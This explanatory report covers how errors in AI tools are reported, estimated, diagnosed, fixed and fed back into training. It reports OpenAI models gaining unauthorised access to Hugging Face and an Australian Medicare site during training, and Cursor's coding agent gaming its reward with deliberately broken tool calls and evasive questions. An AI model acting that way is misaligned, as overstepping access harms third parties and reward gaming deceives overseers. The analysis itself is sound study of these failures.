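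Staff often don't report an event because they don't think it counts. In the 2012 review, they had not considered 62% of the events reportable. A translator might likewise see a wrong date as an ordinary correction. *Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (López-González, Herdeiro and Figueiras, 2009) reviewed 45 studies of why doctors and other professionals don't report these reactions. Lethargy, which included lack of time, appeared in 77% of the studies, and fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion appeared in 72%.

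People are less likely to report mistakes when they get no feedback on earlier reports. Evans, Berry and colleagues (2006) surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in Australia for *Attitudes and Barriers to Incident Reporting*. Both groups named lack of feedback as a barrier more often than any other, with 58% of doctors and 62% of nurses agreeing that it deterred them. Near misses were among the events they were least likely to report. These answers are self-reported, and a busy doctor may find it easier to blame the hospital's lack of feedback than to admit to not making the effort.

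The remedy for underreporting depends on its cause. A button that automatically attaches the input, output and version saves operators effort, but it won't help those who fear blame. Telling operators what happened to their reports is easy, but it encourages reporting only if someone acted on those reports.

### Estimating errors that nobody reported

An office can estimate how many errors it is missing by comparing operators' reports with an audit. Suppose operators report 40 errors over four weeks. Auditors then reread some of the same letters, without seeing the reports, and find 50 errors, 10 of which operators had also reported.

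The operators reported 10 of the 50 errors that the auditors found, or 20%. If they reported 20% of all errors, their 40 reports imply a total of 200. In general, with *a* errors from one source, *b* from the other and *m* in both, the estimate is

*a* × *b* / *m*

which here is 40 × 50 / 10 = 200. The two lists contain 80 different errors, so about 120 remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

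With only ten matches, the estimate is rough. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 110 to 270. The office also has to match the lists carefully, because counting one error as two different ones lowers *m* and makes the estimate too high.

A larger problem is that the method assumes the sources find errors independently, and an obvious error is likely to appear on both lists. In the worked example, 320 errors reach operators in four weeks. Suppose half are obvious and half subtle. Operators notice only the 160 obvious ones and report a quarter of them, which gives 40 reports. The auditors reread a random quarter of the letters, and find every obvious error in them but only a quarter of the subtle ones:

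| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| Reported by operators | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Found by auditors | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by both | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The estimate is 200 errors, but the true total is 320. The auditors' list consists mostly of obvious errors, so it overstates the share of all errors that operators find. The estimate in effect includes the obvious errors but only a few of the subtle ones.

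If the auditors had been equally good at finding both kinds, their 50 errors would have included about 25 obvious ones, and about 6.25 would have matched a report. The estimate would then be 40 × 50 / 6.25 = 320, which is correct even though the operators missed every subtle error. The office therefore needs only one unbiased source. For this estimate, a thorough check of a small random sample by a translator who knows the dialect is more useful than a quick check of everything.

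### When users notice before the developer

Anthropic has published two accounts of periods when Claude's answers got worse. Both times, users noticed the problem before the company's tests detected it. The first account covers August and September 2025. The second, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers March and April 2026 and mainly concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

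| Fault or change | Began | First fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters appeared in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| A bug sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9–10 |
| The default amount of reasoning fell | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| The agent kept losing its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
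| An instruction to be brief hurt coding quality | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Users began complaining in early August 2025, but Anthropic did not open its investigation until late August. Anthropic says the early reports were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Suppose, for illustration, that users complain about 0.1% of normal answers and 1% of degraded ones. The server fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, which would raise the complaint rate from 0.1% to only 0.107%. At the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests, which would raise the rate to 0.244%.

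Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model can score well on a test that checks only the final answer while making more errors along the way. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other.

The reported size of the problem depended on whether Anthropic counted requests or users. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice from early September in which Anthropic said the fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic later reported that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

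The 2026 episode began when users told Anthropic that Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In response, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, and users then complained that Claude seemed less intelligent. A frozen screen is easier to notice and describe than a small loss of quality, so the first complaints described only one side of the trade-off.

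Anthropic started investigating in early March, but neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems at first. The bug that discarded earlier reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions, and an experiment that ran only inside the company made it harder to reproduce. On 14 April, nine days before Anthropic published its explanation, Nolan (2026) reported on users' public complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*.

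Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the faults because users sent reports through its `/feedback` command or posted specific, reproducible examples online. The company's own accounts don't include the number of reports or the share that described a real fault. They also don't show that users generally detect faults better than tests do, because the company would have no reason to write such an account about a fault that its tests caught before release.

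### Discovery and notice in two OpenAI incidents

An error may affect people who don't use the system. In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during internal training or evaluation. One incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the other involved an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

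| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics site |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| First known detection | By Hugging Face, which announced it on 16 July | By OpenAI, no later than 12 August |
| OpenAI told the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| Channel | Contact between the two companies | Email to a public inbox for security tips |

Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day, told Hugging Face, and went public on 21 July. In its first public notice, OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had begun containing the damage before the two companies' teams made contact.

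Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May a team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. After another alarm on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline, then resumed the evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand at the time how significant the agents' actions were. So people had noticed the near misses, but the information had not reached someone who would act on it.

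In the Medicare case, OpenAI gave notice 83 days after the access. For the first 54 days, there is no sign that anyone had recognised the incident. OpenAI found it during a review of past activity that it started after the Hugging Face intrusion, and gave notice 29 days after recording it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts".

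The channel then added more delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government documents, reports that OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September. The agency's security staff first saw it the following afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September.

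OpenAI's account of what the model had accessed also changed. In the email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By the end of September, OpenAI listed credentials among what the model had retrieved from the agency, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It still said that the model had not accessed individual patients' records. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, and said it should have handled its response better.

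An early notice is likely to contain such mistakes, because the investigation has barely started. But waiting for certainty leaves the affected organisation exposed to a weakness it doesn't know about. A sensible compromise is to send a short notice to a named contact at once, mark what is still uncertain, and correct the notice later.

### What the law requires developers to report

Some laws set deadlines for reporting serious cases. They place the duty to report mainly on the developer, or on a company that sells the system under its own name, which EU law calls the provider. The table shows the rules as of early October 2026.

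| Law | Who must report, and to whom | Time limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | Formally applies, but the high-risk rules don't until December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks, to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | In force |
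| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models, to the state | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 days if someone died, and 2 days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was a widespread infringement. In some cases the period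 starts when the organisation using the system learns of the incident, so an operator who delays telling the provider can leave it less time to report.

A provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must then investigate and take corrective action, but it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. For example, replacing a faulty model might stop further errors but also destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

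It is doubtful whether this duty binds anyone yet. Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law published in July postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Without those rules, it is hard to say which providers Article 73 applies to. The amending law also postponed the duty of organisations that use high-risk systems to tell providers about serious incidents. The European Commission issued draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025 but had not published the final guidance by late July 2026.

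The amending law did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market. An internal model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and its involvement might still have triggered the duty.

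California's law covers "critical safety incidents" at companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a model) or from loss of control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This last category requires no injury, so it comes closest to a legal duty to report near misses. Members of the public can also report incidents to the same state office.

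The thresholds in these laws exclude nearly all ordinary mistakes. The translation office could deliver 40 wrong letters every week for years without anyone having to notify an authority. The Medicare incident might not have met the thresholds either, because nobody was hurt and OpenAI says the model saw no patient's records. If it had, and a 15-day limit like California's had run from 12 August, by which time OpenAI had recorded the incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it sent the email.

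## From a report to a tested fix

Suppose one of the ten reports the developer receives in a week says that the tool translated the dialect word for "postponed" as "cancelled". The operator attached the letter, the translation, the tool's version and the glossary, and added that the clinic had confirmed the word's meaning. The developer still has to decide how urgent the report is, reproduce the error, find its cause, choose a fix, test it, release it and tell the operator.

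### Triage

Triage means sorting reports by urgency. The number of reports about an error is a poor guide to how often it occurs. If the other nine reports complain about stiff wording, a developer who starts with the most common complaint will reach the dialect word last. The developer can instead search the log for the word. If it appears in 30 letters to patients that week, any of which could make someone miss an appointment, the developer should handle that report first.

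Some measures are needed before the cause is known. Sending every letter that contains the word to a human translator can start the same day and adds about 30 reviews a week. The developer should also save the model version, settings and glossary, because the next update may overwrite them.

### Why an error may not come back

The dialect error is easy to reproduce because the tool writes "cancelled" every time. Many errors are less consistent. *Chronicle* (2026) proposes a way to turn recorded incidents into tests, and describes reproducing a failure as often the hardest step.

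Part of the variation is deliberate, since a model usually chooses its tokens partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes it always choose the most likely token, but outputs can still differ. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to rounding. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,230 + 8, which rounds to 1,240. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. Other users' requests can therefore change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards may change too.

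Software that keeps the order fixed can solve this. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites a test in which an 8-billion-parameter model gave identical outputs 1,000 times, though it ran much more slowly. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that hardware also affects outputs, and users often can't choose their hardware.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists other reasons an agent's behavior can vary between runs, including retrieved documents, memory, timeouts and live databases. Holding the random choices constant can't stop a web page from changing, so the paper recommends recording what the agent read and what its tools returned, then replaying those records.

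Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how much replay helps reproduce failures. They took 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems and reran the tasks at temperature zero. The same failure recurred in 68% of reruns, but only 41% of cases failed the same way in all three reruns. Replaying the recorded results up to a chosen point and running the system live from there raised these figures to 81% and 52%.

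One clean rerun is weak evidence that a report was mistaken. If a fault causes an error in 30% of runs, five reruns will all be clean 17% of the time (0.7⁵). After a repair, the developer needs about 300 runs without the error to be 95% confident that it now occurs in fewer than 1% of runs.

### Finding the fault

Once the error is reproducible, the developer can change one component at a time and see whether it disappears.

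| Possible location | How it could lead to "cancelled" | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data gave the word the wrong meaning | Look up the word in the data |
| Model | It knows the word but loses track of it in long sentences | Put the word in a short sentence |
| Instructions | A line asking for simple terms blurs the two meanings | Remove the line |
| Retrieved sources | The glossary has a wrong entry | Correct the entry |
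| Tools | The scanning software misread the word | Type the word by hand |
| Interface | The screen shows another letter's translation | Compare the screen with the log |
| Use | The operator selected the wrong dialect | Repeat with the right setting |

These tests can mislead. Adding the word to the glossary may fix the error even though the fault is in the training data, because the glossary overrides what the model learned. The developer would have fixed this word, but other words from the same garbled data would still be wrong.

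A reported failure can also come from a faulty test. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assigns agents' failures to the model, the harness, the environment or the grader. A faulty model may need more training, and a faulty harness may need a redesign. If the grader was wrong, changing the agent could make it worse.

The developer also needs to know whether the error is a one-off. *ProbeAgent* (2026) tests this with "sibling" tasks that could provoke the same error but differ in other details. It classifies the error as a general behaviour of the agent if it recurs in enough of these tasks, and as specific to the original task if it recurs in none. The translation developer could write three new letters containing the dialect word. Three is enough for an error that happens every time, but an error that occurs in 30% of runs would be absent from all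 three letters about a third of the time.

### Locating the wrong step in a trace

The most conspicuous error message may come well after the first mistake. In an example from Wang and colleagues' survey of agent operations, one agent approves a customer's refund but names a field "reason" when the next agent expects "refund reason code". The refund service rejects the request, so the log records the serious error at the second agent, but repairing that agent would leave the first agent's mistake in place.

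Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 traces in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most of them resulted from earlier mistakes. Failures usually started with a reasoning or planning error. A step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if it followed a wrong step than if it followed a correct one.

Because these traces can run to hundreds of steps, researchers have tried using language models to find the decisive step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark for this task. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on it, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Other researchers built harder or more complete tests, including those in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*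 (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Failed runs | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* | Short traces | 25.5% |
| | Long traces | 8.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, five frontier models | Short traces (9 steps on average) | 43–52% |
| | Long traces (29 steps on average) | 25–39% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 complete traces | 30.3% |
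| Zhang and colleagues | 1,140 long traces | 13.2%, or 24.1% with their own method |
| Rahman and colleagues, best of six models | Software tasks | 26.8% |
| | Computer-use tasks | 32.3% |

The two 2025 figures come from *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026). Newer models clearly do better on the same benchmark, but Zheng and colleagues' percentages imply only 28 long traces, so a single trace changes the score by 3.6 points. *Structural Baselines* also reports that the labelled step often falls in predictable positions. A method should therefore have to beat a guess based on position alone.

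Identifying the agent or component responsible for an error is easier than identifying the responsible step. Chen and colleagues' method identified the correct component in 65.9% of cases. When they removed the inputs and the system description, leaving only what the agents had written, accuracy fell to 54% for the component and 17% for the step. This kind of diagnosis is much harder when an operator reports an agent's final answer without its trace.

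Some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible. Rahman and colleagues look for the first mistake, whereas Chen and colleagues would blame a later checker if it was supposed to catch that mistake and didn't. People disagree too, especially about long runs. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement among its annotators of 0.91 on customer-service traces averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on coding traces averaging 120, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as legitimate and records several experts' views of each step.

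Asking several models which step caused a failure doesn't settle the question either. *ReCast* (2026) asked three frontier models to name the step that caused each of 1,496 failures. All three agreed on 766, and people had to decide 384. Even unanimous answers can be wrong, because models make many of the same errors.

More searching helps on very long traces. Raj and colleagues tested models on 50 failed runs whose traces had a median length of 286,000 tokens, and scored from 0 to 1 how well they identified the type of fault. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 0.471 to 0.608 when the researchers repeatedly told it to look for evidence it hadn't read, but only to 0.479 when they asked it to reconsider. GPT-5.5 reached 0.569 with either instruction. On short traces, where the model had already seen nearly everything, more rounds of prompting often turned right answers into wrong ones.

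Specialised training may work better. Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model called Scout on labelled mistakes, and it located first mistakes better than the much larger models. When they used Scout to choose the best of several attempts at each task, an agent's success rate on one benchmark of terminal tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

It is less certain how much knowing which step went wrong improves the repair. In Luan and colleagues' study, rerunning the whole task up to three times repaired at most 6.9% of failures, even with criticism of the failed answer. A single change at the suspicious step repaired 20.2%, a clear gain that still left most failures unrepaired. Wang and colleagues planted one wrong decision in each of 72 agent runs and added 24 clean runs. Their system found every planted step, which is far better than any result in the table and suggests that planted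 faults are easier to find. With error detection and repair alone, 85.4% of all 96 runs ended correctly and safely. Telling the repair system which step was wrong raised this to 87.5%. The difference could be due to chance, although the repairs took fewer steps.

### Choosing a remedy

The developer of the translation tool has several options. The speeds below are rough.

| Remedy | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
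|---|---|---|---|
| Rule or filter that flags the word | Hours | Letters that match the rule | False alarms, missed spellings |
| Changed instructions that explain the word | Hours | Every request | Unrelated translations may change |
| Corrected glossary | Hours to days | Every tool that uses the glossary | Errors where the word has another meaning |
| Stored lesson that the tool retrieves for similar letters | Hours | Letters the tool recognises as similar | A wrong lesson causes new errors |
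| Retraining on corrected data | Weeks to months | Potentially the whole dialect | Regressions anywhere |
| Restricted use, with no letters in the dialect | Same day | The whole dialect | More work for translators |
| Withdrawal of the tool | Same day | Every letter | The office loses all the correct translations too |

The developer could combine these options by flagging the word today, correcting the glossary this week, and retraining the model later. Only retraining removes the fault, but it may not be worthwhile if the glossary correction works and there are few dialect letters. The developer should also give each temporary rule an owner and a review date, or the tool will accumulate rules that nobody is willing to remove.

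Changing a model's instructions is quick, but it affects far more than the reported error. Anthropic's account of its 2026 quality problems shows that an instruction to be brief was enough to hurt Claude's coding.

A stored lesson is narrower, and the tool may fail to apply it. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) followed an agent through 500 tasks and added lessons after its failures. Of its 142 failures, 115 (81%) resembled at least one later failure, so lessons don't reliably prevent repeats. Measuring how many failures the lessons did prevent would require a comparison with the same agent without them.

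### Testing for regressions

Suppose the developer retrains the tool, then runs the old and new versions on the same 1,000 letters to look for regressions (cases that only the old version gets right). Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

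The update fixed 50 letters and broke 20. The three-point gain is unlikely to be luck, since its 95% confidence interval is about 1.4 to 4.6 points. But 20 of the 70 remaining errors came from the update. If the 50 fixed letters had stiff wording and the 20 broken ones have wrong dates, the office may be better off with the old version.

Some of the 20 may not be true regressions, because outputs can vary from run to run even when the system hasn't changed. To check, the developer can run the old version twice and count the letters that go from right to wrong. If about 15 do, most of the 20 could be random variation.

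A test set also has to contain the error that prompted the fix. With 30 dialect letters in every 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about three. The developer should add the operator's letter and similar ones to the permanent test set, so that a later update can't bring the error back unnoticed. For agents, this requires recorded runs. *Chronicle* executes only the changed part of the agent's code and takes everything else from the record, so any difference in the result must come from the change. Its tests caught the original fault in all six incidents in its benchmark, though that is a very small sample.

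### When a better tool makes a worse team

Operators learn where a tool goes wrong and check those places. Suppose all 100 of the old version's errors were in legal letters, which the operators knew to check, and they corrected 90, so 10 got through. The new version makes 50 errors in legal letters, and operators correct 45 of them. It also makes 20 errors in ordinary letters, which nobody checks. Now 25 errors get through, even though the tool makes fewer errors overall.

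Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this in an experiment. People worked through 150 rounds with advice from an AI system that was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern they could learn within a few dozen rounds. After round 75, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. The teams did better if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but worse if it did, despite the more accurate advice. Performance later stabilised as people adjusted, so at least part of the damage came from the transition. A language model's errors may be too irregular for operators to learn so well, in which case an update would make less of their knowledge obsolete.

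The researchers also simulated updates for three high-stakes uses and found that training on more data could improve accuracy while introducing many new errors. To reduce these, they penalised the model more for mistakes that the old version didn't make, which sacrifices some accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusted this penalty to the cases each user meets, which improved the trade-off for some users and worsened it for others.

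The evidence for language models is more indirect. Feng and colleagues' models had similar accuracy but differed widely in how often they admitted failure, which suggests that testing accuracy alone could miss a change that matters to operators.

### Release and reply

If the office began by sending 5% of its 10,000 weekly letters to the new version, only one or two would be in the dialect, so the office would learn almost nothing about the fix. The developer could instead send all 30 dialect letters to the new version and have a translator check them, and also send a random 5% of the other letters to check for regressions. The office has to keep the old version available in case it needs to go back.

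The rule that flags the dialect word should stay in place until this trial is over. The reply to the operator can then give specifics, for example that the tool had learned a wrong meaning, that the new version translated the word correctly in all 30 letters, and that the office has contacted the patients who received the old translation. All operators also need a warning about the new errors in dates, or they will keep checking for the old ones. If the developer decides not to fix an error, the operator needs to know that, and why.

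### Approving updates in advance

An office can replace a translation model at any time, but a company that sells diagnostic AI in the United States may need the regulator's approval to make a significant change. A long review protects patients from a bad update but also leaves them with the old version's known errors for longer.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tries to resolve this with predetermined change control plans. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the application to sell the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. According to National Law Review, the FDA first published this guidance in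 December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

For example, a plan for software that finds tumours in scans could allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require the new version to miss no more tumours than the old one on a fixed test set, overall and for each type of scanner.

One objection is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer foresaw. It could permit retraining on data from new scanners, but not a new way of handling a rare disease, even if doctors' reports showed the need for one. That fix would go through the ordinary process, though it may be more urgent than the retraining. A plan broad enough to cover any fix would give the FDA little to assess.

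Another concern is that the manufacturer judges its own updates. It runs the agreed tests and has a commercial interest in passing them, and the FDA doesn't approve each version before release. Publishing the results, including the number of regressions, would let hospitals check them.

Small losses can also add up. If each update is allowed to miss half a percentage point more tumours of one type than the version before it, the fifth could miss 2.5 points more than the original without any update breaking the limit. A plan can prevent this by comparing every new version with the one the FDA originally reviewed. Even then, radiologists would have to learn the software's new weaknesses after each update, and a test of the software alone doesn't measure whether they have.

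## Training models on operators' feedback

Investigating a report can fix one mistranslated word, but feedback usually arrives faster than anyone can investigate it. In the worked example, operators notice 40 wrong translations a week. If the tool saves every correction they make on screen, including those they don't report, the developer gets about 2,000 corrections a year. The tool can also record the thousands of outputs that operators approve each week. The developer can train the model on both the corrections and the approvals without diagnosing each error.

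### How feedback becomes a training signal

A correction can serve as a training example. The developer pairs the original letter with the operator's corrected translation and trains the model to make each token of the correction more likely. Suppose the model gives "postponed", a word in the correction, a probability of 3%. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability, here −ln 0.03 ≈ 3.5. If the probability rises to 90%, the penalty falls to about 0.1. Training changes the model's weights in small steps that reduce the average penalty over all the examples.

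This method, supervised fine-tuning, shows the model only good outputs. GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot, says the method can teach a model what makes a good edit but can't explicitly teach it what makes a bad one.

A comparison contains both a better and a worse output. An operator who replaces "cancelled" with "postponed" has made one, and a developer can also ask people to choose between two outputs. The developer then uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that scores outputs. In the standard formula, the probability that people prefer output A to output B is

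1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*)))

where *a* and *b* are the two scores. If people choose A 73% of the time, the reward model learns scores that differ by about 1. Reinforcement learning then makes the main model more likely to produce outputs with high scores. The reward model can score outputs that nobody has rated, but the main model may learn to exploit any mistakes in those scores.

Acceptance or rejection can also serve as a reward directly. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how this works in Cursor, a code editor that suggests a programmer's next edit. Suppose the editor should show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

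0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

which is positive only when *p* exceeds 25%. Kalai and colleagues' proposed benchmark scoring gives the same rule at a threshold of 25%, with every score a third larger. But their rule rewards correct answers, while Cursor's rewards accepted suggestions.

Training raises or lowers the probability of each suggestion in proportion to its reward. The calculation requires suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each version to users before it can collect data for the next update.

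### Training on live use at Cursor

Cursor has published two accounts of this kind of training, and all the figures in them are the company's own. Jain's account covers Tab, a model that suggests edits and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

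If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if they used to accept 250 of 1,000 suggestions, they would now accept about 253 of 790. The main benefit would be about 210 fewer unwanted suggestions.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor extended the approach to Composer, its coding agent. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, converts their responses into rewards, and updates the model. It then tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the results are good. A cycle takes about five hours.

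Cursor ran an A/B test, giving different versions of Composer to different users at the same time. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or margins of error.

Cursor also describes two ways in which Composer learned to get better rewards without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded examples with broken tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

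Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such cheating harder to get away with than simulated tests do. They say that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is better by definition. That condition is hard to guarantee. Cursor's monitoring showed fewer edits, but a bad habit in the model that users liked could look like an improvement.

### Learning from what users write next

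Users often explain what was wrong with an answer in their next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn these messages into a training signal without collecting ratings.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests only "yes" or "no". The model answers that yes, water is wet, and the user complains that they had asked for one word. The researchers show the model this complaint and recalculate the probability of each token in its original answer. Suppose the probability of "water" falls from 60% to 6%. The logarithm of the ratio, ln(0.06/0.60) ≈ −2.3, is negative, so training makes that token less likely in similar situations. Training reinforces tokens that become more likely after the complaint, because their logarithm is positive.

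The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark, though by at most 2.6 points. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, which compares the quality of models' answers, but lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and coding prompts.

These conversations came from old logs in which other models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4) wrote the answers. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports gains from a fixed set of conversations, and predicts larger gains if a deployed model keeps learning from its own conversations. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that does this by storing an agent's runs from ordinary use and training on them in the background.

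A developer can also use feedback without changing the model's weights. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents learn through a separate memory, from feedback that arrives only after they finish a task. The weakest feedback indicates only whether the result was correct, and a stronger kind supplies the right answer, as an expert reviewer might.

### The argument for more feedback

Users can provide free evidence about a model's quality every time they use it, so a model that learns from this evidence should improve with use. *Position* (2026) makes this case for agents that receive a reward after deployment, and argues that ignoring the reward will "leave performance on the table indefinitely".

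For feedback on a translation tool or a chatbot, the argument relies on four premises:

- Operators know which outputs are right.
- They reward right outputs over wrong ones.
- The outputs they review are representative of the rest.
- Nobody manipulates the feedback.

When these premises fail, collecting more feedback can reinforce the mistake.

### When operators can't see the result

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested the first premise with a small agent that handled airline and retail requests from 30 simulated customers a day. A separate model judged whether each conversation had succeeded from how the customer ended it, and every night the agent trained on the successful ones. The customers saw only the conversation, so they couldn't check whether the agent had made the right changes in the company's database.

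The separate model interpreted the customers' messages correctly, but customers often thanked the agent for work it had failed to do. One asked to cancel all their flights and thanked the agent at the end, even though it hadn't completed the task. About 80% of the conversations the agent trained on were failures. The table shows the percentage of test tasks that an agent with 1.7 billion parameters completed before and after 30 days, averaged over three runs.

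| What the agent learned from | Airline | Retail | Telecom (never practised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 |
| Customers' reactions | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 |

Bad feedback explains only part of the decline, because the agent that learned from true outcomes also got worse overall. About three quarters of its successful conversations concerned airlines, so it may have lost other skills. The two agents differed most clearly on airline tasks, where the one that learned from true outcomes improved and the other almost stopped succeeding.

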